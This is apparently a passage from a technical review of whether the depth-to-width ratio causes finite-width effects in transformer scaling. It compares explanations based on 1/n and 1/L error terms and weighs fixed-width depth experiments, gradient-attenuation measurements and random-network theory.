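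At a fixed number of parameters, changing $r$ changes both width and depth, so a best ratio can exist even if nothing in the network depends on $L/n$. *Neural Scaling Universality* explains the best ratio as a balance between two errors, neither of which is a correction that grows with $L/n$. The first is of order $1/n$ and arises because a narrow model must store more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The second is of order $1/L$, and *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes it to layers that do nearly the same thing and whose errors partly average out.

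The two explanations predict different effects from adding layers at a fixed width. Extra layers should never raise the loss of a well-trained model if the errors are of order $1/n$ and $1/L$, but they should eventually raise it if harmful corrections grow with $L/n$.

Experiments at fixed width are inconclusive. At width 512, Fahim and Karim's models had losses of 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. The loss neither rose nor fell steadily with depth, and with one seed the differences may be partly noise. In Dey and colleagues' tests at width 256, deeper models consistently did better under CompleteP but not under the other rules, which suggests that a large depth-to-width ratio is not harmful in itself. But CompleteP's smaller branches also stop random variation from building up with depth, so the result does not rule out finite-width effects under the other rules.

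The gradient measurements give a more direct test. If $L/n$ controlled how gradients weaken, the number of layers over which they shrink by a given factor would be proportional to the width. Fahim and Karim found that this number grew as $n^{0.44}$, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.50 for the exponent, so doubling the width increased it by about 36% instead of 100%. Depth and width therefore interact in these transformers, but not through $L/n$.

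Another possible cause is that, in the standard design, each block adds a similar amount to a signal that grows with depth, so later blocks change the signal by a smaller proportion. This would happen even in a network of infinite width. Wang and colleagues found that the deeper layers of standard models became increasingly alike, while hyper-connections and full attention residuals kept them different. This fits their finding that only the newer designs kept improving with depth.

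The theory of random networks also does not predict the best ratios found in these experiments. Roberts and Yaida's estimate $r^*$ applies to plain networks. For a ReLU network with the 50,257 outputs of a typical language model, the estimate gives a depth of less than one layer at any width below about 190,000.

To identify the cause, an experiment needs to change the random variation while keeping the shape fixed. Day and colleagues did this for plain tanh networks by replacing Gaussian starting weights with orthogonal ones, which prevented most of the rise in test loss at large depths. This is much better evidence for finite-width effects than a comparison of shapes, although it applies only to plain networks. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* argues that poor shapes amplify errors, and accepts that this explanation needs the same kind of test. It calls for experiments that change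 error amplification within a fixed architecture, or change the architecture at equal computation.
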